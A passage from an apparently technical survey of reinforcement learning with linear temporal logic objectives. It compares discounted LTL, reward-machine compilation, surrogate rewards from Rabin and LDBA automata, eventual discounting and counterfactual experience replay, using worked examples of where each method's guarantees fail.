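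With a single proposition, each step has two possible labels, so 230 steps give 2²³⁰ histories, or about 10⁶⁹. The theorem is still correct, because its definition of PAC-MDP requires only a bound on the number of mistakes that is a function of the numbers of states and actions, the size of the formula, the error and the failure probability. The bound doesn't have to be polynomial. The same goes for the 2023 theorem of Yang and colleagues, whose proof uses histories of states and actions. Both theorems show that learning is possible in principle, but neither gives a practical algorithm.

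A learner needs less data than the number of histories suggests. Suppose the learner has a generative model and estimates every transition distribution so that no event's probability is off by more than η. Over T steps, these errors change a policy's expected score by at most ηT, however much of the history the policy uses. In an environment with three states and two actions, about 87 million samples per state-action pair are enough to give ηT = 0.05 at T = 230 with 99% confidence, by a standard concentration bound. The best policy for the estimated model then has an expected score within 0.1 of the best possible over those 230 steps. The number of samples needed grows with the square of T rather than exponentially. Computing the policy is harder, since a planner may still have to consider every history.

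The horizon also grows as λ approaches 1. For ε = 0.1, it is 2,302 steps at λ = 0.999 and 23,025 at λ = 0.9999. No single bound could cover all values of λ, and the definition of PAC-MDP does not list λ among the quantities the bound may depend on, so the description of λ has to count as part of the formula's size.

### Why different discount factors require unlimited memory

For ordinary LTL, an optimal policy needs only finite memory. Discounted LTL can require infinite memory, because an agent may have to balance parts of the formula that lose value at different rates.

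The counterexample in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* has three states. The agent starts in s₀ and moves to s₁ at a random time. It then decides when to move on to s₂, where it stays. Proposition p₁ holds in s₁ and p₂ holds in s₂. The formula is

F G p₁ ∧ F p₂,

where the first F has discount factor λ₁, the other operators have λ₂, and λ₁ is smaller than λ₂. The first part favours a long stay in s₁ that starts early, and the second favours an early arrival in s₂. If the agent spends k₀ steps in s₀ and k₁ steps in s₁, its score is

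min( λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀ + k₁) ).

A longer stay in s₁ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best k₁ is therefore close to the point where they are equal, which is where

λ₂^k₁ = 1 / ( (λ₂/λ₁)^k₀ + 1 ).

Since λ₂/λ₁ is greater than 1, the right-hand side shrinks as k₀ grows, and k₁ has to grow with k₀. For λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best choices are as follows.

| Steps spent in s₀ | Best number of steps in s₁ | Score |
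|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 127 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 203 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 475 | 0.005 |

To play optimally, the agent must remember how long it spent in s₀, and this time has no upper limit. An agent with finite memory chooses the wrong k₁ for some k₀, and since every k₀ has a positive probability, its expected score is below the optimum.

The loss can be tiny, though. An agent that stops counting at 50 loses at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, on runs that stay longer in s₀. In general, for every ε > 0, some finite-memory policy is within ε of the optimum. Computing an exactly optimal policy is a more serious problem, which Alur and colleagues list as open for formulas with several discount factors, even when the transition probabilities are known.

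With a single discount factor, finite memory is enough, but the amount needed can depend on λ. For F p ∧ G ¬p, the agent should wait about 69 steps before reaching p if λ = 0.99 and about 693 if λ = 0.999, so it needs a counter that goes up to that number.

### Compiling a formula into a reward machine

If all the operators share one discount factor λ, Alur and colleagues translate the formula into a finite reward machine whose discounted sum of rewards equals the formula's score on every run. The learner can then run the machine alongside the environment and apply any standard algorithm for discounted reward, including those with PAC guarantees.

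The construction starts with small machines. The machine for p reads one label, then gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step if p held and 0 at every step if it did not. Since (1 − λ)(1 + λ + λ² + …) = 1, the discounted total is 1 if p held and 0 otherwise. Negation replaces each reward c with 1 − λ − c. The machine for X φ waits one step with zero reward, then runs the machine for φ.

Disjunction is harder, because the combined machine has to pay the larger of two totals before it is clear which one will be larger. It therefore runs both machines and keeps track of the gap between them. If the machines have earned discounted totals R₁ and R₂ after n steps, the machine stores the scaled difference

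ζ = (R₁ − R₂) / λⁿ.

From this point on, either machine can earn at most λⁿ more, which corresponds to 1 on the scale of ζ. Once ζ reaches 1, the second machine can never overtake the first, so the combined machine drops it. If ζ falls to −1, it drops the first. Otherwise, when the two machines pay r₁ and r₂ at the next step, the update is

ζ ← (ζ + r₁ − r₂) / λ.

At each step, the combined machine pays the amount by which the larger total has grown.

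The paper illustrates this with p ∨ X q and λ = 2/3, for which each machine gives a reward of either 1/3 or 0. Suppose p holds at the first step and q at the second. At the first step, the machine for p gives 1/3 and the machine for X q gives 0, so ζ becomes (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. From the second step on, both give 1/3, and ζ grows by a factor of 3/2 each time, to 3/4 and then 9/8. Once ζ exceeds 1, only the machine for p remains, and the total score is 1. If p fails at the first step and q holds at the second, ζ goes from 0 to −1/2 and then −5/4, so only the machine for X q remains, and the total score is 2/3.

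The example also shows why ζ takes only finitely many values. When both machines keep producing the same reward, ζ stays at 0 if it is already 0. Otherwise the update divides it by λ at every step, so it soon leaves the range from −1 to 1. If only one machine keeps producing reward, the gap moves steadily in that machine's favour. This no longer works with two discount factors, because the maximum remaining reward shrinks at a different rate for each machine and no common scale exists.

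F φ ("eventually φ") is a disjunction with infinitely many terms, since φ can hold now, at the next step, or at any later step. The machine for F φ starts a new copy of the machine for φ at every step and drops each copy once it can no longer have the highest total. After the first non-zero reward, new copies start with a growing disadvantage, so the machine eventually stops adding them. The construction for "until" must also track minimums, for which it uses sets of sets of copies.

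The appendix proves that the resulting machine is finite but gives no bound on its size, which can be enormous. For F p and λ = 0.99, the machine keeps starting copies for 68 steps after p first holds. Its state records which of these copies read p, so it has at least 2⁶⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁰) reachable states. Alur and colleagues mention an optimisation that removes copies that can never win, but leave it out of their proof for clarity. With it, the machine has about 140 states. A machine built by hand needs only two states, one that gives reward 0 until p holds and one that gives reward 1 − λ forever afterwards.

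The machine's size matters because sample bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning grow with the number of states in the product of environment and machine. With a small machine, the existence theorem gives a usable guarantee. The paper does not quantify how much the optimisation saves for nested formulas, and it reports no implementation or experiments.

### What a high score can hide

All of these theorems are about the expected score, which can be high for a policy that violates the undiscounted formula with certainty. Suppose an action keeps the robot out of the stairwell, but each time the robot takes it, it slips in with probability e. From the definition of G, the expected score of always taking this action is

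(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λe).

For λ = 0.99 and e = 0.0001, the score is 0.990. But the robot is certain to enter the stairwell eventually, after 10,000 steps on average, so its satisfaction probability for G ¬stairwell is 0. Even a policy that enters the stairwell about once in 900 steps would satisfy a PAC guarantee with an error of 0.1. Raising λ to 0.9999 lowers the score for e = 0.0001 to 0.50, but makes the horizon in the PAC proof a hundred times as long.

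Discounting can also reward a violation. Suppose the task is F p ∧ G q, which means reach p and always keep q true. With λ = 0.99, a route that reaches p at step 200 and never breaks q scores the smaller of 0.99²⁰⁰ and 1, which is 0.13. A route that breaks q at step 69 and reaches p at step 70 scores the smaller of 0.495 and 0.500, which is 0.495, so an agent that maximises the score takes the second route. The logic is meant to work this way, and Alur and colleagues describe the optimal policy for this formula as one that tries to keep q true for about 69 steps and then heads for p as quickly as possible.

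Because conjunction takes the minimum, the agent may also have no reason to improve the part of its task that already scores higher. On the 200-step route, G q does not lower the total if it scores at least 0.13, which it does once q has held for the first 15 steps. A robot that breaks q after that gets the same score as one that keeps q true forever.

The formula q U p removes part of the problem, because the route that breaks q before reaching p scores 0, while the compliant route still scores 0.13. "Until" therefore strictly prohibits breaking q on the way to p, even with discounting. It does not protect q once the robot reaches p, and adding G q doesn't help much. Even then, a robot that reaches p at step 200 and breaks q at step 201 still scores 0.13.

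Recurrence has a similar problem. The formula GF c scores 1 minus the largest value of λⁿ(1 − λʷ), where n is any step and w is the wait from that step until the next visit to the coffee room. Suppose λ = 0.99 and the robot first visits at step 10, then every ten steps. The first wait gives the largest value, so the score is 0.904. If the robot instead stops for good after its visit at step 240, the final wait is infinite but starts so late that it gives a smaller value than the first wait. The score is still 0.904, so it is not evidence that the robot will keep visiting.

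### Geometric LTL and finite traces

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) defines geometric LTL, which makes the truth of a formula random instead of giving it a score. Every temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring at each step. F p is true if p happens before the operator expires, and G q is true if q holds until then. If λ is the probability of surviving a step, F p succeeds with probability λⁿ when p first holds at step n. A single operator therefore has the same expected value in geometric LTL as in the score-based logic.

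The two logics treat conjunction differently. Geometric LTL evaluates both parts in parallel, and each operator expires independently, so on a fixed run the probabilities of F p and G q multiply. The 200-step route that never breaks q still has a value of 0.13, but breaking q at step 15 now lowers it to 0.02. The agent therefore has a reason to keep q true until the operators expire. The route that breaks q at step 69 has a value of 0.25, so the violating route also scores higher under geometric LTL, though by a smaller margin.

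Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear. The logic defines a formula's meaning through a small MDP that tracks progress on the formula. For GF p, this MDP restarts the inner F only after the previous attempt has ended, whereas LTL requires F p to hold from every step. Yang and colleagues proved that geometric LTL is PAC-learnable. The examples in the 2017 paper show planning rather than learning. On a grid of 25 squares where the agent occasionally slips, it has to reach red without touching blue and then go to green. Combining the grid with the formula gives an MDP with 98 states.

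LTL over finite traces has simple algorithms, but some formulas lose their usual meaning when every run ends. As Alur and colleagues point out, GF p and FG p both mean that p holds at the last step. Discounted LTL distinguishes the two. With λ = 0.99, for a lamp that alternates between on and off, starting with on, GF on scores 0.99 and FG on scores 0.01.

### When a graded score is the better objective

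Discounting gives the agent a reason to act promptly. Without it, a policy can be as slow as LCP's policy for the office and the coffee room. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a smaller example with undiscounted scores. An agent in state 0 can stay there or move to state 1, and its task is F(state 1). The best achievable score is 1 however long the agent has already waited, so staying always looks as good as moving, and a policy that picks the highest-valued action may stay forever. With discounting, moving now is worth λ and moving one step later is worth λ², so a policy that picks the highest-valued action moves at once. Instead of discounting, the 2026 paper looks for a policy that reaches the highest score in the shortest time.

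Unlike the satisfaction probability, the score also changes little when the model has small errors. In the stairwell example, it falls by less than 0.01 when e rises from 0 to 0.0001. Littman and colleagues make the same argument for geometric LTL.

When no policy can satisfy the original formula, the discounted score still distinguishes better policies from worse ones. If every route carries some risk of a slip at each step, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0 for G ¬stairwell. With λ = 0.99, the discounted score is 0.91 for a slip probability of 0.001 and 0.99 for 0.0001, so the agent takes the safer route. Discounting suits a machine with a limited working life, provided the designer sets λ to match it. At λ = 0.99, events after the first few hundred steps have little effect on the score.

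A discounted formula can still express objectives that a plain reward on the environment's states cannot. Littman and colleagues describe an agent with two routes to a goal. The first always passes through a bad state once. The second avoids it, but with probability p the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the agent to reach the goal without touching a bad state, so the second route is better for every p below 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state leads the agent to choose the second route. With p = 0.3, no penalty does, because an agent that gets stuck incurs it at every step. The formula "not bad until goal" favours the second route in both cases, because its memory records whether the agent has already touched a bad state.

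Few papers since 2023 appear to build directly on the reward-machine construction. *DeepLTL* (2024), which trains a single neural policy to follow many formulas, discounts the rewards it gives at accepting automaton states. For F a, its objective equals the discounted LTL score. The paper leaves to future work how the two are related for other formulas and how to combine its method with the reward machines of Alur and colleagues.

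## Replacing LTL satisfaction with a discounted reward

Unlike discounted LTL, surrogate rewards keep a formula's ordinary true-or-false meaning and discount only the agent's reward for visiting accepting states. Researchers have proposed several such rewards since 2014. Maximising the earliest can produce a policy that is not the most likely to satisfy the formula, even as the discount factor approaches 1. Maximising the later ones also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula if their parameters pass a threshold, but the threshold depends on the environment.

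### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

In 2014, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues translated the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each with a set of good transitions and a set of bad ones. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, good transitions occur infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. The learner picks one pair, then receives a reward R₊ for each good transition and a penalty R₋ for each bad one.

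Hahn and colleagues restate the claim: if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, provided R₋/R₊ is high enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. They give two counterexamples to this claim.

The first has four rooms in a square, and the robot starts in the north-west room. In each room it can rest or go. Going takes it to the other room in the same row with probability p and to the other room in the same column with probability 1 − p. The robot has to settle permanently in the north-east or the south-west room and never enter the south-east one. It can do this with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

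However, the automaton has a separate pair for each of the two permitted rooms, and the reward comes from only one pair. If the learner picks the north-east pair, a robot that lands in the south-west goes on moving, which takes it into the forbidden room with probability p and back to the start otherwise. Its probability x of settling in the north-east satisfies

x = p + (1 − p)²x, and hence x = 1/(2 − p).

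The other pair gives 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2, both values are 2/3, so the robot fails a third of the time at a task it could always complete.

The second counterexample needs only one pair and no penalties. One action satisfies the formula with certainty, but a gamble on an event of probability p earns more reward whenever p is above 1/2. As described earlier, this happens because frequent accepting transitions earn more than rare ones. Raising the discount factor does not help, because as it approaches 1, ranking policies by discounted reward becomes equivalent to ranking them by average reward per step.

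### A reachability problem with parameter ζ

Hahn and colleagues avoid both problems by using an LDBA and turning the task into reachability. They add a sink state t to the product MDP, and the agent's only goal is to reach it. Each accepting transition leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as before.

A run that keeps making accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, however rare they are. A run that would make only k of them reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ. The frequency of acceptance therefore no longer matters, and the only error comes from runs that accept a few times and then fail. If p_ζ(π) is the probability that policy π reaches t, then

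V(π) ≤ p_ζ(π) ≤ V(π) + (1 − ζ) f(π),

where f(π) is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-run behaviour. (The value p_ζ is the same as under eventual discounting with factor ζ.)

The theorem follows from this inequality. There is a threshold ζ′ such that, for every ζ above it, any policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the satisfaction probability. It is enough that

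(1 − ζ′) f_max < δ,

where f_max is the largest f(π) over all deterministic memoryless policies and starting states, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best of these policies and the next best. With f_max = 20 and δ = 0.02, ζ has to exceed 0.999. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy that reaches t with probability 1 cannot have a path to a dead end.

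A poor choice of ζ can still mislead a learner in that case. In a model with 41 states, one action led through a chain of accepting transitions to a dead end, and another led to an accepting loop with no accepting transitions on the way. Q-learning ran for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps. At low ζ, it could not distinguish the two actions, so its policy mixed them and satisfied the formula half the time. At higher ζ, it chose the right action. A dead-end chain with 20 accepting transitions, for example, has a value of 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5 and 0.18 at ζ = 0.99. But a high ζ makes the reward rare. At ζ = 0.999, the agent needs 1,000 accepting transitions on average to reach t.

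### Why one discount factor is not enough

*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (LCRL) also builds its reward from an LDBA. It claims that maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. It also claims to find a policy that satisfies the formula if one exists, but it counts any policy with a satisfaction probability above zero, even one that fails 99% of the time.

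Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, say the 2019 version of this approach gives a constant reward at good states and uses a constant discount factor. They call it technically flawed and credit a 2020 paper by Hahn and colleagues with demonstrating this.

A short calculation shows the difficulty with any reward of this form. Suppose a run first visits an accepting state after L steps and then returns to one every m steps. With a reward of 1 per visit and a single discount factor γ, it earns

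γᴸ / (1 − γᵐ).

Every such run satisfies the formula, so ideally all would earn the same reward. The delay L is harmless only if γ is close to 1, but then the total reward is about 1/(m(1 − γ)), so a run that accepts at every step earns about ten times as much as one that accepts every ten steps. A small γ removes most of this difference, but then any delay greatly reduces the reward. So there is no threshold above which a discount factor is safe in general.

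### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two roles. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts everything after it by γ_B. All other states pay nothing and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. The run in the previous calculation now earns

γᴸ (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γᵐ⁻¹),

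which approaches 1 for every L and m as γ approaches 1 with γ_B fixed.

Their theorem states that each policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to zero. Because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, a corollary gives a threshold γ′ above which the reward-maximising policy also maximises the satisfaction probability. In the proof, γ′ is large enough that every policy's value is within d_min/2 of its satisfaction probability, where d_min is the smallest non-zero difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies.

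The experiments used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In one, a robot on a grid had to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one, and each move went sideways with probability 0.2. The shortest route had a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had found a longer route that avoided this risk. At γ = 0.99999, 100 extra steps reduce the value by only 0.1%, so these settings suited the task.

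Other environments would need different settings. With the same two factors, a policy that satisfies its formula with certainty but takes 100 other steps between accepting visits has a value of only 0.91 inside the loop. It would therefore rank below a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 and then accepts at every step. Conversely, a dead-end chain of 20 accepting states still has a value of 0.18, as it did with ζ = 0.99.

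### How close to 1 the discount factor has to be

Delay before the first accepting visit can also change which policy wins. Suppose one action certainly reaches an accepting loop in 100 steps, and another reaches it in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails for good. If every state in the loop is accepting, the loop has a value of exactly 1 under the two-factor reward. The first action is then worth γ¹⁰⁰ and the second 0.9γ. The certain action wins only if

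γ⁹⁹ > 0.9, and hence γ > 0.9^(1/99) ≈ 0.9989.

At γ = 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, the certain action has a value of 0.37 and the gamble has a value of 0.89, so the agent takes the gamble and fails one time in ten.

If the certain route takes 1,000 steps instead, γ must exceed about 0.9999. With γ = 0.99999, the certain route is optimal under the discounted reward if it takes no more than about 10,500 steps. The threshold also rises as the gap in satisfaction probability narrows. If the short route succeeds with probability 0.999, the 100-step route is optimal only for γ above about 0.99999.

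No value of γ chosen in advance is safe for all environments. For any γ below 1, if the certain route is long enough, γ^(L−1) falls below 0.9 and the agent prefers the gamble. This problem is separate from the shortage of data behind the impossibility theorem for PAC learning, because an agent that knew every transition probability exactly would still take the gamble for its higher expected discounted reward.

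A designer can set γ extremely close to 1, but then a wasted step barely lowers the value. At γ = 0.99999 the reduction is only 0.001%, so a learner with noisy estimates can hardly distinguish steps that make progress from steps that don't.

### Choosing the parameters from the environment

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, generalise this reward and try to tell users how to choose its parameters. Shao's thesis develops the method further. The method adds a counter n to the product MDP to record how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a maximum of K. An accepting state gives a reward of Rₙ, which is at most U, and has a discount factor of 1 − Rₙ. Other states have a discount factor of γ. When K = 0, this is the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

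The counter lets a designer give smaller rewards for the first few accepting visits than for later ones. In Shao's motivating example, the top row of a grid contains accepting states that are easy to find but lead to a dead end. The agent can satisfy the formula only by passing through a random gate elsewhere. Small early rewards reduce the incentive to enter the top row and encourage the agent to explore.

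Shao's proof that suitable values of U and γ exist covers every reward in this family, and a sketch of the proof gives explicit values,

U = 1/C_∅ and γ = 1 − 1/(C_∅ N + C_F).

- C_∅ is the expected number of accepting visits before the run gets stuck in a dead end.
- C_F is the expected number of non-accepting states visited before the run reaches a component where it can accept forever.
- N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits in that component.

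Shao describes these values as sufficient, but neither formula includes the gap between the best and second-best policies, which both earlier thresholds depend on. In the 100-step example, C_F is 100, N is 1 and no run accepts before it fails. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.99, and at that value the agent takes the gamble.

The formula for U can fail in the same way. Suppose one route passes through ten accepting states and then always gets stuck, while another satisfies the LTL formula with probability 0.5. The formula for U gives 0.1. If every visit to an accepting state gives the full reward of 0.1, the first route has a return of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, which is higher than the second route's return even though the first never satisfies the LTL formula.

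For users who don't know these quantities, Shao proposes |S|/p_min as an upper bound on C_∅ and C_F, and |S| as an upper bound on N. These are not always upper bounds. For example, a robot might need three successful moves in a row, each with probability 0.1, and return to the start after every failure. It would need 1,110 steps on average, but with four states |S|/p_min is only 40. The theorem that suitable values exist does not depend on these estimates, so it still holds. But the formulas are better used as starting points for tuning than as safe settings.

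Shao used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 in all experiments and computed the learned policies' satisfaction probability with PRISM, a program for verifying probabilistic models. This check is sound because it does not rely on the surrogate value, but it requires a known model.

### When the Bellman equation has several solutions

To avoid the problems that delay causes, one can set γ = 1 and discount only at accepting states. Xuan and colleagues point out that several methods published between 2021 and 2023 allow this, including Shao and Kwiatkowska's. The objective is then well defined, but the usual way of computing it can fail.

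Q-learning and similar methods rely on the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. For a fixed policy and the two-factor reward, it is

V(s) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) if s is accepting, and
V(s) = γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) otherwise,

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy.

Xuan and colleagues give an example with three states. From s₁, action α leads to s₂, which is accepting and loops to itself, and action β leads to s₃, which is not accepting and also loops to itself. For s₂ the equation is V(s₂) = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V(s₂), whose only solution is 1. For s₃ with γ = 1, it is

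V(s₃) = V(s₃),

which every number solves. The true value of s₃ is 0, because the agent never receives a reward there. But an algorithm that settles on V(s₃) = 2 has also solved the equation, and it will choose β, which never satisfies the formula.

Xuan and colleagues prove that the true value function is the unique solution if γ < 1, or if γ = 1 and the values of all states in rejecting components are fixed at 0. A rejecting component is a set of non-accepting states that the run never leaves once it enters, and in which it can reach every state from every other.

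For γ < 1, every step shrinks errors by at least a factor of γ, so the solution is unique. For γ = 1, the proof first considers only the accepting states and the probabilities of moving from one to the next. Each such move is discounted by γ_B, so the values of the accepting states are unique. Every other state outside the rejecting components eventually leads to an accepting state or a rejecting component, so its value is also unique.

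This theorem covers a fixed policy. Learning the best policy involves a different equation, which takes the maximum over actions. Suppose a robot in a corridor can stay or leave, and leaving satisfies the formula with probability 0.5. With γ = 1, the equation for the corridor is

V = max(V, 0.5),

and any number from 0.5 upwards solves it. Fixing the corridor's value at 0 is not an option here, because the corridor is a rejecting component only for a robot that stays.

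Starting all values at 0 solves the problem when the model is known, because repeated updates then rise to 0.5 and stop, but it is not enough for Q-learning. If the robot is lucky on its first few attempts to leave, its estimate for leaving may rise to 0.7, and its estimate for staying then rises towards the same number. Later attempts bring the estimate for leaving back to 0.5. The estimate for staying can never fall, because each update moves it towards either its own value or a larger one, so the robot then prefers to stay in the corridor forever.

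*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) explains that the usual convergence argument does not apply at γ = 1 because it requires both a unique solution and a discount at every update. Hahn and colleagues' reachability problem also does not discount time, and Bozkurt and colleagues warn that Q-learning on that problem may never lower its estimates if they all start at 1.

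### What convergence of Q-learning adds

If γ is below 1 and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates hold, Q-learning on a finite product MDP converges to the optimal values of the surrogate reward. If γ also exceeds the threshold γ′, the greedy policy eventually maximises the satisfaction probability. Together, the two theorems give a model-free asymptotic guarantee for LTL. Shao's convergence theorem covers a version that omits the counter from the Q-table, on the ground that the optimal policy does not depend on it.

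A nearly optimal policy also has a guarantee if the surrogate is accurate. If every policy's value is within e of its satisfaction probability, a policy whose value is within η of the best has a satisfaction probability within η + 2e of V_max. For e = 0.01 and η = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.04. But again, nobody knows e without knowing the environment.

Convergence can also be very slow when γ is close to 1. In a dead end, each update multiplies a wrong initial value by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, as in Shao's experiments, the error halves after about 690 updates, but with γ = 0.99999 it takes about 690,000. The standard convergence theorem also doesn't cover a constant learning rate, which those experiments use, because random outcomes keep moving the estimates.

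If γ is below the threshold, Q-learning still converges, but to the wrong policy. In the 100-step example with γ = 0.99, more data only bring the estimated values closer to 0.89 for the gamble and 0.37 for the certain route. Both are correct values under the surrogate reward, so a user cannot detect the problem from them alone. Raising γ during training might help. Xuan and colleagues describe the two discount factors in the method by Bozkurt and colleagues as converging to 1 in this way, although the original experiments list a single value for each. The standard convergence theorem assumes a fixed γ, so raising it during training requires a separate proof.

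## Discounting only at accepting states, and average reward

If rewards are discounted at every step, an agent may prefer a fast policy that might not satisfy the formula to a slower one that certainly will. One way to remove this bias is to discount only at accepting states, and the other is to maximise the average undiscounted reward per step.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, pay a reward of 1 at every accepting state of the product MDP. Each visit to an accepting state multiplies all later rewards by γ, and the steps in between leave them unchanged. The third visit is therefore worth γ² whether it happens at step 3 or at step 3,000,000. A run with k accepting visits earns 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹, and a run with infinitely many earns 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ gives a score between 0 and 1,

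S(π) = E[ 1 − γᵏ ],

where γᵏ counts as 0 if k is infinite. With γ in place of ζ, this equals the probability of reaching the sink in the construction of Hahn and colleagues.

Every satisfying run now scores 1, however slow it is. For every γ, the certain 100-step route from the previous section scores 1 and the shortcut scores 0.9. With ordinary discounting, the certain route scored higher only if γ exceeded 0.9989.

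As in the construction with the sink, a run that makes k accepting visits and then fails scores 1 − γᵏ instead of 0. The excess is at most k · ln(1/γ), so

V(π) ≤ S(π) ≤ V(π) + ln(1/γ) · O(π),

where V(π) is the satisfaction probability and O(π) is the average number of accepting visits on the runs that fail. Voloshin and colleagues conclude that the policy π_γ with the highest score satisfies

V_max − V(π_γ) ≤ 2 ln(1/γ) · O_max,

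where O_max is the largest O(π) of any policy. (The factor 2 is unnecessary, because the score is never lower than the satisfaction probability.) If failing runs make at most five accepting visits on average, γ = 0.99 limits the loss to about 0.10 and γ = 0.999 limits it to about 0.01. The theorem holds for every γ between 0 and 1 and doesn't assume a gap between the best policy and the second best.

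### A loop that rarely breaks

O_max can be very large. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails immediately. A second policy follows a loop that visits an accepting state once per round, but each round has a probability e = 0.0001 of ending in a permanent failure. The loop is certain to break eventually, so its satisfaction probability is 0. Its score is

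(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γe),

which is about 0.99 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises the score therefore chooses the loop. It chooses the other policy only if (1 − γ)/γ is less than 9e, which requires γ to exceed about 0.9991.

The theorem is correct here but uninformative. The loop makes 10,000 accepting visits on average before it fails, so at γ = 0.99 the bound on the lost probability is about 201. To exclude the loop, the bound must be below 0.9, which requires γ > 0.999955.

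The loop's score has the same form as the discounted LTL score of G ¬stairwell for a robot that slips with probability e, with rounds in place of steps. Eventual discounting therefore removes the penalty for delay but is as tolerant of rare failures as discounted LTL.

How close γ must be to 1 depends on how rare a failure can be. If e were one in a million, γ would have to exceed 0.999991, and no single γ below 1 works for every e. Knowing the minimum transition probability p_min rules out some values of e, but e can be much smaller than p_min. For example, if the loop breaks only when four moves in a row go wrong, each with probability 0.1, then e is 0.0001 although p_min is 0.1. So a safe γ derived from p_min must also account for the number of states, and in the worst case 1 − γ shrinks exponentially with that number.

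Whether the loop is a bad choice depends on how long the system will run. The loop survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.905, slightly better than the other policy's 0.9. After about 1,050 rounds the other policy is more likely to still be working, and by 10,000 rounds the loop's probability of survival has fallen to 0.37. Voloshin and colleagues similarly write that even when eventual discounting fails, it selects a policy that is hard to distinguish from a successful one. They suggest requiring good behaviour for a long but finite time instead.

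For a finite MDP, O_max is finite because it only has to cover the deterministic memoryless policies on the product, and there are finitely many of these. For an infinite class of policies it may be infinite, for the same reason that no bound M covers every policy in the theorem on CyclER. Voloshin and colleagues point out that computers have finite precision, so they can represent only finitely many policies. O_max is then finite, but it can still be very large. For example, a robot that takes a short cut on one round in 10¹⁶, with a 1% risk of a permanent fall each time, makes about 10¹⁸ visits before it falls. For the theorem to limit the loss to 0.1, 1 − γ must then be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but the largest double-precision number below 1 is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

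The theorem also gives no method for finding the best policy. Eventual discounting does not discount steps outside accepting states, so its Bellman equation can have the wrong solutions that Xuan and colleagues describe.

### Counterfactual experience replay

An agent rewarded only at accepting states may never reach one. Voloshin and colleagues address this with LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER), which reuses each step of real experience for every state of the automaton.

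Suppose the office robot walks from the corridor into the coffee room. LCER stores this step three times:

- If the robot had been waiting for the office (q₀), it would still be waiting, with reward 0.
- If it had been waiting for coffee (q₁), it would have completed a round and moved to q₂, with reward 1.
- If it had just completed a round (q₂), it would have returned to q₀, with reward 0.

So before the robot has ever found the office, it can learn the value of entering the coffee room while waiting for coffee. If the automaton allows jumps, LCER also adds those, because a jump changes only the automaton's state.

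This relabelling is exact for Q-learning. The probability of the next square depends on the current square and the move, not the automaton's state, and the next automaton state follows from the label by a known rule. Each relabelled step is therefore a genuine sample from the product MDP, which LCER can produce without knowing any transition probabilities. Q-learning can use these samples because its updates do not depend on which policy chose the action.

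However, the three samples share one observed outcome. If a wheel slip has never occurred in the data, it is missing from all three samples. LCER spreads information across the automaton's states, but it provides no new information about rare transitions, so the impossibility theorem still applies.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need whole runs instead of single steps. LCER changes the automaton's initial state, recomputes the later states from the recorded labels, and adds a copy of the run for each moment at which the agent could have jumped. For FG yellow ("eventually stay in the yellow region forever"), one 20-step run yields a copy for every possible time at which the permanent stay could begin. Relabelling is less well justified here, because the network chose its actions based on the real automaton state and might have chosen differently in the relabelled one. PPO corrects for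 this mismatch only within limits, and Voloshin and colleagues do not prove that the correction is sufficient.

They tested LCER on seven combinations of environment and task, with ten random seeds each.

| Environment | Task | Method | Steps per run | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, a 10 × 10 grid | Alternate between two areas forever and avoid a third | Q-learning | 100 | 0.99 |
| Pacman, a 5 × 8 grid | Collect the food and always avoid the ghost | Q-learning | 100 | 0.999 |
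| FlatWorld, five possible moves | Settle in yellow | Q-learning | 20 | 0.95 |
| FlatWorld, five possible moves | Alternate between yellow and red, and avoid blue | Q-learning | 50 | 0.95 |
| FlatWorld, continuous moves | Settle in yellow | PPO | 20 | not listed |
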